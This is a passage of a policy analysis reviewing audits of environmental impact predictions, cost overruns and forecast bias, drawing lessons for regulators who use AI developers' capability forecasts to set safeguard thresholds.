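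A forecast about schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, was much harder to rate. Federal housing officials wrote that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for children from a new development. Enrolment at the local school had already fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been right if the development had added anywhere from no pupils to 300. Culhane put it in a separate category for vague forecasts whose range included the actual impact.

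### What share of predictions came true

Culhane began with a random sample of 150 environmental impact statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then narrowed it to 29 projects of different types. His team picked 239 predicted impacts and checked them using agency records and 120 interviews. He rated 65 of them, or 27 percent, as close to the forecast, and four more as complicated but basically accurate. Another 64 were within the range of a vague forecast. Only 15, about 6 percent, clearly contradicted the forecast. The other 91 included 25 impacts that were smaller than forecast and 18 that never clearly appeared.

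Culhane's results could support either the agencies or their critics, because he found a clear contradiction in only 6 percent of cases, but about 70 percent of the forecasts fell short of being accurate. He called the forecasts "not inaccurate" and explained that he had chosen the double negative on purpose. He also gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt, because he thought the auditor had to prove a forecast wrong. For example, if an impact hadn't happened yet, he placed the forecast in the second-best of his four accuracy groups.

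In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. They judged 383 of the 488 predictions they could audit (79 percent) to be accurate or nearly accurate. They couldn't audit the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague, or the answer depended on when someone checked. The 383 predictions make up 44 percent of all 865.

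The audit shows only that between 44 and 88 percent of the 865 predictions were accurate. The lower figure counts every prediction that nobody could check as a failure, and the upper figure counts them all as correct. The 79 percent figure applies to the whole set only if the unchecked predictions were as good as the checked ones. It is a reasonable first guess for a new prediction that is clearly worded and that someone will monitor. The 44 percent figure is more useful to an official who wants to know what share of the predictions in a typical assessment anyone will ever confirm.

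The highest rate comes from *Effective Impact Prediction*, a South African master's dissertation by Molefe. It compared the assessments for two power stations and a pumped-storage scheme with audit reports, aerial photographs and interviews. Of the impacts that the assessors predicted, 85 percent occurred. This standard is lenient, because a prediction of dust counted as correct if there was any dust. The electricity company, Eskom, was still carrying out the projects, so many long-term effects could not have appeared yet. The result shows that the assessors were good at listing likely effects, which is considerably easier than predicting their size.

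Other audits also found that assessors rarely overlook an impact completely. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across their 28 projects, and Culhane's interviews revealed three, two of them minor and beneficial. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise reports that in the few existing studies, assessors seldom miss an impact but often get its size wrong. Very little will be left out of a long enough list, and Molefe suspects that consultants deliberately predict many impacts so as not to be caught omitting one. Some unpredicted impacts may also have gone unnoticed, since monitoring stations tend to be placed where assessors expected an effect.

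None of these ratings show how large the errors were. The safety margin in the previous section depends on the average and spread of the errors, and nobody can calculate either from a label such as "nearly accurate". Graham Wood (1999) used a method that could provide both. In three case studies, he subtracted the predicted impact from the monitored impact at different points around the site and analysed the differences statistically. The method requires a numerical prediction and good monitoring data, and most projects have neither.

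### Predictions nobody could check

The Aberdeen audits show most clearly how predictions become impossible to test. The team studied two Scottish oil terminals, Sullom Voe and Flotta, and two projects in northern England, the Redcar steelworks and the Cow Green reservoir.

| | Sullom Voe | Flotta | Redcar | Cow Green | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions found | 52 | 459 | 220 | 60 | 791 |
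| Not audited: wording too vague | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Not audited: project design changed | 0 | 6 | 160 | 18 | 184 |
| Not audited: required conditions never arose | 6 | 395 | 0 | 6 | 407 |
| Not audited: no data on the impact | 8 | 36 | 36 | 7 | 87 |
| Audited | 27 | 17 | 21 | 29 | 94 |
| Accurate | 18 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 44 |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 33 |
| No firm conclusion | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 |

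The team could audit only 94 of the 791 predictions it found, or 12 percent. It reached a firm conclusion on 77 of those, and 44 of the 77 were accurate. That is 57 percent of the predictions with a clear result, and less than 6 percent of all 791.

The 12 percent figure makes the assessors look worse than they were. More than half of the 791 predictions depended on conditions that never arose. Nearly all of those came from Flotta, where the assessors had used a technique that generated hundreds of separate predictions about how spilled oil would behave in different winds. These could be tested only if the matching spills occurred. Excluding these conditional predictions, the team audited about a quarter of the remaining predictions.

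The main obstacle at Redcar was that the company modified its design after the assessors had calculated the air pollution, which made 160 of the 220 predictions obsolete. At Sullom Voe, the assessors worked while engineers were still designing and building the terminal, and they incorporated changes as they went along. None of their predictions became obsolete in this way. An AI developer that changes its training plan after filing a forecast would leave a regulator with the same problem as at Redcar, because even an excellent forecast would be for a model that the developer didn't train.

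Cow Green never had a formal environmental assessment, so the team took most of its predictions from transcripts of parliamentary committee hearings. Among predictions with a clear result, 52 percent were accurate for Cow Green and 60 percent for the other three projects together. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson concluded that the formal assessments had done no better, and they saw no sign that prediction had improved between 1966 and 1976.

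The table also understates how vague the predictions were, because the team interpreted unclear wording wherever it could. It gave up on statements such as "the likelihood of objectionable odours reaching local inhabitants is small". In Culhane's larger collection, agencies had put numbers on fewer than a quarter of their forecasts. Only 14 percent of the forecasts had none of the weaknesses he counted, such as a missing unit of measurement or an unclear direction of change.

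The forester Peter Duinker argued at the Banff conference that a wrong number is better than an untestable phrase. In his example, wildlife officials in New Brunswick believed that deer needed mature forest for shelter in winter, so they required logging companies to keep tree cover on 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area. The companies could calculate what this cost them, but nobody had forecast deer numbers under different logging plans, so nobody could tell whether the rule helped the deer. With a numerical forecast and regular counts, the officials would at least have learned from an error that some assumption was wrong.

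Culhane disagreed. In his view, Congress made agencies write thousands of impact statements so that officials would think about consequences and face questions from the public and from other agencies, not to provide auditors with good data. The forecast about the St. Paul schools was useless to an auditor, but it was sensible and told residents what they needed to know.

Culhane's defence of vague forecasts is reasonable when a forecast only informs a discussion, but much weaker when the forecast determines whether a project may go ahead. An official who relies on vague forecasts can't find out which assessors to trust, and the assessors can't learn from their mistakes. Vagueness also protects people who make bad predictions more than those who make good ones, so an audit that excludes vague forecasts may well exclude some of the worst ones.

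### Which predictions held up

The clearest successes were predictions of direct physical effects that appeared soon after construction, like the blasting and the layers in the reservoir. Engineers understood these processes, and someone was measuring them. Some predictions were certain to be correct, such as that a family would have to move if a new road took its land. Culhane put a few of these in a separate category so that they wouldn't inflate the number of good forecasts.

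It is less clear that physical predictions as a whole do better than biological ones. Culhane rated 36 percent of the physical forecasts and 24 percent of the biological ones as close, but their average scores on his four-point scale were almost identical. He had little evidence on biological impacts, since his team obtained only nine sets of numerical data on them. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments* quotes the ecologist Treweek, who wrote in 1995 that ecological prediction was weak mainly because ecosystems are complex and long-term data are scarce. The scarcity of data also makes it hard to find out how weak the predictions are.

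Economic forecasts, which often depended on what other people would do, had the lowest average accuracy of Culhane's four main subjects. The Corps of Engineers justified deepening the Massachusetts harbour by predicting that oil companies would switch to larger, more efficient tankers. The engineering was sound, but the number of large tankers fell because their main customer closed its wharf at about the time the work finished. Culhane also found that forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate group of all, and none earned a "close" rating. If that holds more generally, an overall success rate will overstate the accuracy of the predictions that people argue about most.

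#### Birds and wind farms

The best test of an ecological prediction comes from the hills near Tarifa in southern Spain, close to a main migration route for European birds. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues studied 53 proposed wind farms there in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*. Observers spent more than 7,200 hours counting birds at the sites before construction. Planning authorities ranked the sites by risk, using the counts, the distance to nests and the presence of endangered species, and approved 20 of the safer ones. Once the turbines were running, trained staff searched for dead birds every day and found 596, including 138 griffon vultures.

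The predictions were almost unrelated to the deaths. The number of birds observers had counted per hour explained 0.04 percent of the variation in deaths per turbine between wind farms. The official risk indexes did no better, and some of the supposedly safest sites had some of the highest death rates. Counts of a single species were more predictive. The number of vultures flying over a site explained about 14 percent of the variation in vulture deaths, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

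One explanation is that the authorities had already rejected the most dangerous sites. If all 20 approved sites were fairly safe, the remaining differences between them might be mostly luck, and the assessments could still have been good at identifying dangerous sites. Ferrer and colleagues replied that the approved and rejected sites overlapped a great deal in their counts of vultures and kestrels, and that the death rate at the approved sites, 1.33 birds per turbine per year, was among the highest ever recorded.

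The second reply shows that the approval process failed to keep deaths low, but not that the rejected sites would have been no worse. The sample also has only 20 wind farms, so a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The audit gives good reason to distrust total bird counts for choosing among sites that have already passed a first screening. Like every audit that covers only completed projects, it can't be used to judge how well the screening itself worked.

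Ferrer and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation of what went wrong. Birds follow air currents, which depend on the shape of the land, so a turbine in the wrong place can kill many birds even where few fly past. Vulture deaths varied nearly three times as much between turbines on the same wind farm as between wind farms. The observers had counted birds across whole sites before anyone had decided where the individual turbines would stand, so more hours of counting would probably not have helped much.

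#### Mitigation at metal mines

In Culhane's audit, promises of mitigation were the most reliable type of forecast. His team checked 35 and rated 22 as close, and builders had nearly always carried out what the agency had promised. But he mostly checked whether the work had been done, not whether it prevented the harm, and at American mines mitigation often failed to prevent it.

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) examined 25 US metal mines. Many of the mines' assessments made two predictions about water pollution, one without mitigation and one assuming the mitigation would work. With mitigation, nearly all the assessors expected the water to meet legal standards. Mining pushed pollution above those standards in surface water at 15 of the 25 mines and in groundwater at 13. The table shows how often the assessors at those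 mines had predicted a low impact.

| | Mines that exceeded standards | Low impact predicted without mitigation | Low impact predicted with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface water | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Groundwater | 13 | 2 | 10 |

The cruder predictions, which ignored mitigation, gave much better warning. Those that included mitigation forecast clean water at almost every mine, so they were little help to a regulator trying to tell the good mines from the bad ones.

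Two basic facts about a mine would have been more helpful: whether it was close to surface water, and whether its rock had a raised potential to produce acid or release contaminants. Both were true of 13 mines, and 11 of these exceeded the standards for surface water, compared with four of the other twelve. A regulator who had flagged those 13 mines would have caught 11 of the 15 that exceeded the standards, with two false alarms. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would have worked, because the researchers used the highest potential recorded in any of a mine's assessments, and some of those assessments date from after the problems had begun.

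The sample may also make the industry look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers chose mines partly because their water records were easy to obtain, and 72 percent of the 25 had shallow groundwater or springs on site, compared with 59 percent of the 71 mines whose assessments they read. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against damage from mining, supported the study. But the pollution figures come mostly from government files, and a modest bias in the sample couldn't explain failures at more than half the mines. The results may also worsen with time, because acid can take years to form, so mines with clean water could still fail to meet their predictions.

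The accuracy of a prediction seems to depend less on whether the process is physical or ecological than on how many steps separate cause and effect. These failures involved water chemistry, which is a physical process. But for the water below a mine to stay clean, the assessors must understand the rock and the groundwater, the engineers must design the right barriers or treatment, and the company must keep them working for decades. Cumulative effects, where several projects together do more damage than any one of them, involve even more steps. Audits that follow one project at a time can hardly test predictions about these effects.

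### Probabilities and accidents

The audits provide almost no evidence on whether assessors' forecasts were well calibrated. Only one of the 1,105 forecasts in Culhane's collection included a numerical probability. In 87 percent of them, he had to infer the level of confidence from words such as "will" or "could". The Aberdeen team built a scale for such words, on which "will" meant certainty, "likely" meant high probability and "might" meant low probability. Calculating a calibration score from these words would require guessing what probabilities the assessors had in mind. EIANZ notes that assessors still tend to avoid expressing uncertainty, partly because they want to look confident and avoid challenges.

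Predictions about rare accidents are even harder to check, because most projects never have one. Hunsaker and Lee looked for US energy projects that had both an impact assessment and a serious accident. They found four suitable cases, with mixed results.

The government's assessors had expected only localised fires at an underground oil store in West Hackberry, Louisiana. In September 1978, oil came up a well during maintenance and its vapour caught fire. The fire killed a worker and burned for six days, and the well released 72,000 barrels of oil. The assessors for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline predicted that spilled oil would kill the plants it coated. This was too pessimistic for two spills, where some vegetation survived even in heavily soaked ground. At one of those sites, cleanup crews caused much of the damage by trampling the soil.

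The regulator's estimate for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was surprisingly accurate. In 1976 it calculated that a major loss of cooling water would expose the people living within 50 miles to a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. After the accident in 1979, different groups estimated the actual dose at between 300 and 3,500 person-rem, with an average of 1,900. The calculation had assumed a large break in the cooling system, but in the actual accident a relief valve stayed open and the operators turned off the emergency pumps.

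Hunsaker and Lee picked only projects where an accident had happened, so these cases can show whether assessors correctly predicted an accident's effects but not whether they correctly estimated its likelihood. Checking the likelihood estimates would require following many similar facilities for many years, including all those that had no accidents.

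## Which way the errors ran, and why

A success rate of 79 percent doesn't show whether the wrong predictions were too optimistic or too pessimistic. An unnoticed optimism bias in the forecasts could damage a threshold rule more than random errors of the same size.

Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards for any AI model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous abilities. Two developers each forecast scores of 47 for ten of their models and 53 for another ten, and every forecast is wrong by 5 points. In each group of ten, five of the first developer's models score above the forecast and five score below it. All of the second developer's models score above the forecast.

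| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 5 | 5 | 505 |
| Lean | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second developer never raises a false alarm, but it misses twice as many crossings as the first, and misses are the more harmful error. Averaging several independent forecasts would reduce the scatter but not the bias.

On the other hand, a consistent bias is easy to correct once measured. A regulator that knew about the second developer's bias could add 5 points to each of that developer's forecasts and make no mistakes, but it couldn't do the same for the first developer.

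### Promised benefits and untested mitigation

Companies that want to open a mine usually forecast its benefits as well as its harms, because officials weigh jobs and tax revenue against the environmental damage. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the forecast benefits of three coal mines in British Columbia with the actual results. The mines provided 59 percent of the forecast jobs and paid 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax.

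Three mines is a small sample. *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) covers 27 mines that the province approved and that were due to open between 1995 and 2022. Thirteen have never operated. Across the 24 mines with usable data, production averaged 23 percent of the forecast, but this is a slightly unfair test of the trade-off because a mine that never opens also does much less damage. The 11 operating mines with enough data produced about half of what their owners forecast. Jobs at operating mines were also about half the forecast, though only four mines had enough data. Results varied widely. The Willow Creek coal mine, which opened seven years late, produced 82 percent less than forecast, while the Brucejack gold mine produced 5 percent more. The production figures exclude anything a mine produced after its forecast closing date, so part of the shortfall comes from delays.

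Officials had little chance of noticing any of this. The Canada Climate Law Initiative (2025) reported in October that British Columbia still had no mechanism for comparing mines' economic performance with their applications.

The clearest sign of optimism in predictions of harm is the audit of American metal mines, where assessors who assumed that mitigation would work expected clean water almost everywhere. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found similar confidence in 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, California and Queensland. About a fifth of the statements rated impacts both before and after mitigation. In these, assessors planned mitigation for 447 impacts they considered significant and concluded that it would make 425 of them insignificant. None of the 68 documented both how well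 the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. Nine statements covered mines at risk of acid drainage, which can last for decades or centuries, and eight of those considered only the short term.

Singh and colleagues didn't check what happened afterwards, so the 425 impacts can't be counted as errors. Some of the mitigation surely worked, but a 95 percent success rate is a lot to assume without evidence, and the assumption always favours the project.

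### Construction costs and passenger numbers

The best statistics on forecasting bias come from transport, because researchers can compare forecast and actual costs and passenger numbers across hundreds of projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual construction costs of 258 projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28 percent. The average was 45 percent for the 58 rail projects, 34 percent for the 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for the 167 roads. The standard deviation across all projects was 39 percentage points, which is larger than the average overrun. Estimates had not improved over 70 years.

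In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the same researchers studied traffic on 210 projects in 14 countries. First-year passenger numbers on 25 rail projects were on average 51 percent below forecast, or 40 percent below if two unusual German projects are included. Planners of Bangkok's Skytrain forecast 2.5 times the traffic it got, so its platforms are too long for the trains that now run there.

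Half of the 183 road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Actual traffic averaged 9.5 percent more than forecast, so the road forecasts were slightly too low on average, whereas the rail forecasts leaned heavily towards too many passengers.

Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) describes underestimated costs and overestimated benefits in a later sample of 2,062 projects from 104 countries.

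### Errors in the other direction

Environmental assessors also overestimate harm. EIANZ reports that over-prediction and under-prediction are both common. The forecasts for two oil spills from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline were too pessimistic, and some impacts in Culhane's audit were smaller than forecast. The forecasts in that audit included benefits, so a smaller impact did not always mean less harm.

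Even for construction costs, the size of the underestimate depends on when someone made the estimate. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) found that estimates for Swedish transport projects rose by 28 percent on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7 percent between the go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise during planning. Eliasson also cites Italian research in which public authorities tended to overestimate what they would need, possibly because they feared running out of money.

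Some forecasts are pessimistic on purpose. When engineers promise that blasting will shake a building by no more than a stated amount, most readings should be well below that amount. An auditor who mistook this upper limit for a best guess would wrongly conclude that the engineers tend to overestimate the shaking.

A forecast meant to be cautious can still turn out to be optimistic. American officials set budgets for large transport projects so that 70 percent should stay within them. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that only 53 percent of 68 projects did, and that the average overrun was about 8 percent. An AI developer should therefore state whether its forecast is a best guess or a score it is, say, 95 percent sure the model won't exceed.

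The bias was strongest in forecasts that helped a project win approval or money, such as those for mining jobs, rail passengers and the success of mitigation, but this doesn't show that the forecasters were lying.

### Honest optimism, strategy or selection

Planners can be sincerely overconfident. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the most experienced member how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The experienced member had known about those other teams when he made his own guess, but he hadn't used that knowledge because he was thinking only about this project.

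Honest optimism may explain more of the errors than Flyvbjerg and colleagues think. They argue that a whole profession should have learned from its mistakes in 70 years, but large projects take so long that many forecasters may never learn how their forecasts turned out.

The researchers prefer a harsher explanation, that promoters misstate the figures to get projects approved. The most direct evidence comes from interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning researcher. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its estimated passenger numbers for a local politician. In the 2005 study, managers or researchers gave "deliberately slanted forecasts" as the second most common reason for errors in rail forecasts, though not as a main reason for errors in road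 forecasts. But Wachs had few cases, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have no final proof of lying.

Errors can also lean one way when the original forecasts are unbiased. Suppose ten projects would each cost 100 million, and unbiased estimates for them range from 80 to 120 million, half of them too low. A government that funds the five cheapest-looking projects will see every one of them go over budget. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested the size of this effect by simulating errors in the estimates for 461 proposed Swedish projects and choosing the 100 that looked best. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects had average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 percent. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, these rose to about 30 percent, which is as large as many of the overruns in studies of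 real projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, and argue only that average overruns can't prove it.

Either strategic exaggeration or selection could explain the contrast between rail and road. Rail promoters usually compete harder for funding, so they gain more from exaggerating. But harder competition also means that governments reject more proposals, and the more they reject, the further the approved projects will fall short of their forecasts, even if no promoter exaggerates.

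Other evidence could separate the explanations:

- If selection is the cause, the lean should disappear when auditors include the rejected projects. They usually can't, because nobody built them. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that needs only completed projects. Under selection, and if errors simply add to a project's true value, the overestimate should be smaller for projects that turned out better. A constant exaggeration wouldn't produce that pattern.
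- If promoters are misstating the figures, their private estimates should be less favourable than the ones they publish. Honest optimists would believe the same number in both places.
- Honest optimism should shrink when forecasters see how their earlier forecasts turned out. Strategic forecasters already know and have no reason to change.

In British Columbia, selection by the government can't explain much, because officials rejected only five mines while approving more than thirty. But companies choose when to apply, and if they tend to do so when metal prices are high, an ordinary fall in prices will make their forecasts look too optimistic. Economic problems such as low prices were the most common reason for delay.

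### Who pays the forecaster

Mining companies in British Columbia hire the consultants who carry out their assessments, and a consultant who often predicts serious harm may lose clients. A consultant can avoid such predictions without lying, because a model of groundwater or dust involves many defensible assumptions and the consultant can keep choosing the ones that predict less harm. EIANZ lists conscious and unconscious bias of this kind among the sources of error.

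Who loses money if the forecast is wrong may matter even more. Park describes a 2002 review for the UK Treasury that found an average overrun of 47 percent on 39 conventionally funded public projects, but only 1 percent on 11 where private investors had taken on much of the risk. This fits the idea that people forecast more carefully when their own money is at risk, though the second group is tiny. In Park's later sample, eight projects of that type went over budget by an average of 9 percent.

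Private finance does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. The company building the Channel Tunnel told investors in its 1987 share prospectus that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. An optimistic figure helped the directors raise other people's money.

### Correcting a lean

In reference-class forecasting, planners do what Kahneman's team neglected to do: choose a group of similar past projects, find out how far those projects missed their forecasts, and place their own project within that distribution. If comparable railways attracted half the forecast passengers, planners should roughly halve their own forecast unless they have good reason to think they forecast better than the others did.

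ITF (2015), from the International Transport Forum, describes an uplift as a correction that officials add to a new estimate, based on past overruns for that type of project. The UK Treasury made uplifts compulsory for major projects in 2003, after its review found an average overrun of 38 percent across 50 projects. Park examined 39 British transport projects that officials approved under this rule and found an average overrun of 5 percent. Of these projects, 62 percent stayed within budget, compared with a target of 50 percent.

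Some of this improvement is automatic, because an uplift makes the budget bigger and so shrinks overruns even if the forecasters have learned nothing. The earlier review also covered many kinds of public project, while Park's sample contained only transport. Still, the budgets were about right on average, which is the purpose of an uplift. Results for individual projects continued to vary widely, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and one project cost 176 percent more than its budget.

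Critics worry that planners will submit even lower estimates once they know that officials will add to them. According to Park, Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little where promoters were misstating figures on purpose, while Kahneman thought it would work if an independent body applied it. The British results support Kahneman's view, though they come from one country. Eliasson objects that adding the same percentage to every project's estimate leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so it can't help a government pick better ones. This objection matters much less for a capability threshold, where the regulator compares each forecast with a fixed line, so adding 5 points to every forecast would change which models need safeguards.

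If a regulator clears only the training runs with the lowest forecasts, the cleared models will on average score higher than forecast, even if the developer's forecasts are unbiased overall. The regulator should therefore estimate bias from all of the developer's runs, or it could mistake the effect of its own cut-off for dishonesty.

Outside review also seems to help. Eliasson cites research showing that Norway radically reduced overruns by having external reviewers check initial cost estimates. This supports having an outsider check a forecast, a smaller step than having an outsider write it. An independent author has less reason to favour the project but also knows less about it, so their forecasts might be less biased but more variable. That could be worth accepting where misses are far worse than false alarms.

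### Which way an AI developer would lean

The transport and mining records don't show whether AI developers' forecasts tend to be too high or too low, so the rest is reasoning from incentives. A developer benefits from telling investors that its next model will be very capable and telling a regulator that the same model will have little dangerous ability. If its forecast to the regulator is too high, it immediately faces delay or extra security, whereas a forecast that is too low hurts it only if the model crosses the threshold, someone notices, and the regulator imposes a penalty. Developers who test their own models could also make a low forecast look right by testing half-heartedly.

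Honest optimism would push AI forecasts the other way, because an engineer who is too hopeful about a model overestimates its abilities, including the dangerous ones, and raises false alarms. For a dam, optimism and strategy both lead to underestimates of harm. An AI company might also exaggerate the danger to impress investors or to look responsible. The direction of the error is therefore less predictable for AI than for dams or railways, and it could differ between a developer's forecasts of ordinary test scores and its forecasts of dangerous abilities. If the forecasts were accurate for ordinary coding tests but regularly too low for cyberattacks, a regulator would have reason to suspect strategy, although cyberattacks might simply be harder to forecast.

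The regulator could also compare what a company tells different audiences. The ability to find flaws in software is both commercially valuable and dangerous. If a company promises investors a model that can replace expert security researchers, but tells the regulator that the model will stay well below the cyberattack threshold, it should have to explain the difference. It may have a good explanation, such as different assumptions about tools or safeguards.

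An uplift for AI would need a reference class, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that choosing one is harder for unfamiliar technologies. Past training runs by all developers are the obvious choice, though there are few of them. Basing the uplift on each developer's own recent errors would discourage deliberately low forecasts, because a developer that filed one this year would face a larger correction next year. However, it would leave the regulator with even fewer cases.

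Developers have more incentive to forecast low when the legal consequences are larger. A developer gains little from a low forecast if it only has to disclose the forecast, but a great deal if it could avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties that way. Forecasts that were unbiased when they had no legal consequences could therefore become biased low once a regulator used them to grant exemptions or permits.

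## Whether the predictions changed approvals

Even an accurate, unbiased forecast changes nothing if the official would have made the same decision without it. Researchers have tried to find out how often environmental assessments change decisions, mostly by asking the people involved.

### What officials said about their decisions

*The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviews this research, most of it European, and concludes that EIA plays a limited role in whether a project gets consent (official permission) and in how its developer designs it. The table gives the main results it collects.

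| Study | Influence on consent | Influence on design |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 30 decisions (1994) | Much help 23%, some 60%, little 14%, none 3% | Not studied |
| UK, 47 projects (1994) | Important 44% | 51% modified |
| UK, 10 public inquiries (1995) | Major, substantial or considerable weight 60%, some or moderate 40% | Developers reported changes to 10% |
| International, 324 people (1996) | Very influential 23%, moderately 46%, marginally 25%, not at all 2% | Very influential 14%, moderately 42%, marginally 32%, not at all 8% |
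| UK, 15 planning officers (1996) | Much 20%, some 60%, little or none 20% | Not studied |
| UK, Germany and Spain, 18 projects (1996) | Not studied | 95% modified |
| UK, 40 decisions (1997) | Substantial or considerable 35%, some or moderate 26%, marginal 29%, none 5% | 68% modified |
| Netherlands, 100 projects (1997) | Clear impact on opinions 68% | Clear impact 52% |
| England and Wales, 58 planning officers (2002) | Large 28%, medium 46%, small 24%, none 2% | Not studied |

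Most people chose an answer somewhere in the middle. In the 1997 British study, planning officers, who advise on applications, also judged what would have happened without the assessment. An officer thought the decision would have gone the other way in only one case (3 percent). In 47 percent of cases, the officers said the assessment had made no difference to the decision. In the rest, they thought the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, for example by giving them information for setting conditions.

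People may also overstate the influence of a process they took part in. A Dutch review of ten assessments found an effect on the consent decision in two cases from the project documents alone, and in four when the researchers also reconstructed events. The people involved believed there had been an effect in six. Some influence probably goes unrecorded, but British officials who claimed that an assessment had more than a marginal influence hadn't reflected this in their own summary reports on the projects.

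These studies are small, many date from the 1990s, and an officer's guess about what would have happened otherwise is weak evidence. But planning officers had no obvious reason to understate the effect of their own procedure, so the 3 percent figure is hard to dismiss.

### Why few refusals are hard to interpret

Officials rarely refuse projects that have been through an assessment. When Singh and colleagues collected their 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, officials had approved 78 percent of the projects, refused 4 percent and not yet decided on the rest, so they had refused about one in twenty of the projects they had decided on. Cashmore and colleagues include a 1996 survey of 14 jurisdictions, in which six reported no refusals and eight reported refusing between 1 and 20 percent of projects. British Columbia rejected five mines and approved more than thirty, which is also within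 the 1 to 20 percent range.

A low refusal rate could mean that the review is weak, or that it is strict enough to keep very damaging projects from reaching a decision. Suppose developers in two countries each consider 100 projects, 30 of them very damaging. In the first country, developers know the review is strict, so they drop those 30 before applying, and officials refuse 2 of the other 70. In the second, developers apply for all 100 and officials refuse 3. Both countries refuse about 3 percent of applications, but only the first has stopped most of the damage.

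Some evidence supports the more favourable reading. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) cites a Dutch evaluation that found developers withdrawing unsound projects because of EIA. It also describes a dam planned for Taiwan's Liwu River. Critics ridiculed the first assessment, which tried to give the loss of scenery a numerical score. After a second, independent assessment and a new look at the economics, the government halted the dam and made the area a national park. Nobody knows how many developers never apply because they expect to fail, and Cashmore and colleagues think that number would be extremely difficult to measure.

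A regulator of AI training runs would have the same difficulty. Besides counting its own refusals, it could learn more by asking developers to record the runs they cancelled or changed after making a forecast.

Regulators can also refuse many projects and still predict harm poorly. The authorities near Tarifa approved fewer than half of the proposed wind farms, yet their risk scores had almost no relation to how many birds died at the approved sites.

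### How a predicted effect becomes "insignificant"

Officials seldom work directly from the predicted numbers. Assessors first judge whether each predicted effect is significant, and the decision-maker often sees that judgment rather than the number. An accurate prediction that dust near a school will rise by a fifth may not affect the decision if the assessors call the rise insignificant.

Assessors mostly judge whether an effect is significant without a fixed rule. Singh and colleagues found that all 68 statements in their sample relied on professional judgement for most or all of their findings on significance. About half used numerical thresholds for some effects, but 69 percent did not clearly describe the criteria for calling an effect significant. The median statement reported two significant effects from the project itself and none from its combination with other projects. These low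 counts could mean either that only fairly harmless projects get as far as a full statement or that the methods make a finding of significance unlikely.

Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, looked at cases where a number should have settled the matter. They examined ten assessments from British Columbia, in which assessors used thresholds for less than 10 percent of the things they were assessing, such as water quality or human health. Whenever a predicted effect exceeded its threshold, the assessors still found a reason to call it insignificant. They gave several kinds of reason:

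- The effect would cover a small area or not last long.
- Conditions already exceeded the threshold before the project.
- The model behind the prediction was uncertain.
- A different, less strict threshold was more suitable.

Any of these arguments can be sensible in a particular case. But if the aim is to avoid harm, the argument from uncertainty is backwards, because a less certain forecast needs a wider safety margin. An AI developer could easily adapt the others, for example by saying that rival models already have the dangerous ability or that a different test measures it better.

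In UBC Science's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, Jackie Lerner, one of the researchers, explains that governments in British Columbia usually follow the assessment report's conclusion, and that a project whose effects are labelled significant generally doesn't go ahead. Developers usually hire the consultants who choose the label, so her colleague Kai Chan wants regulators to pick the consultants and developers to pay them.

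Some practitioners objected to *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, and the journal published a critique by Hegmann. In *Response to Critique* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2019), the researchers said Hegmann had accused them of defaming assessors and of wanting to turn EIA into a scientific enterprise. The study covered only ten assessments, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere, and it doesn't prove that any particular judgement was wrong. But if assessors were weighing each case on its merits, at least a few of the exceedances should have counted as significant.

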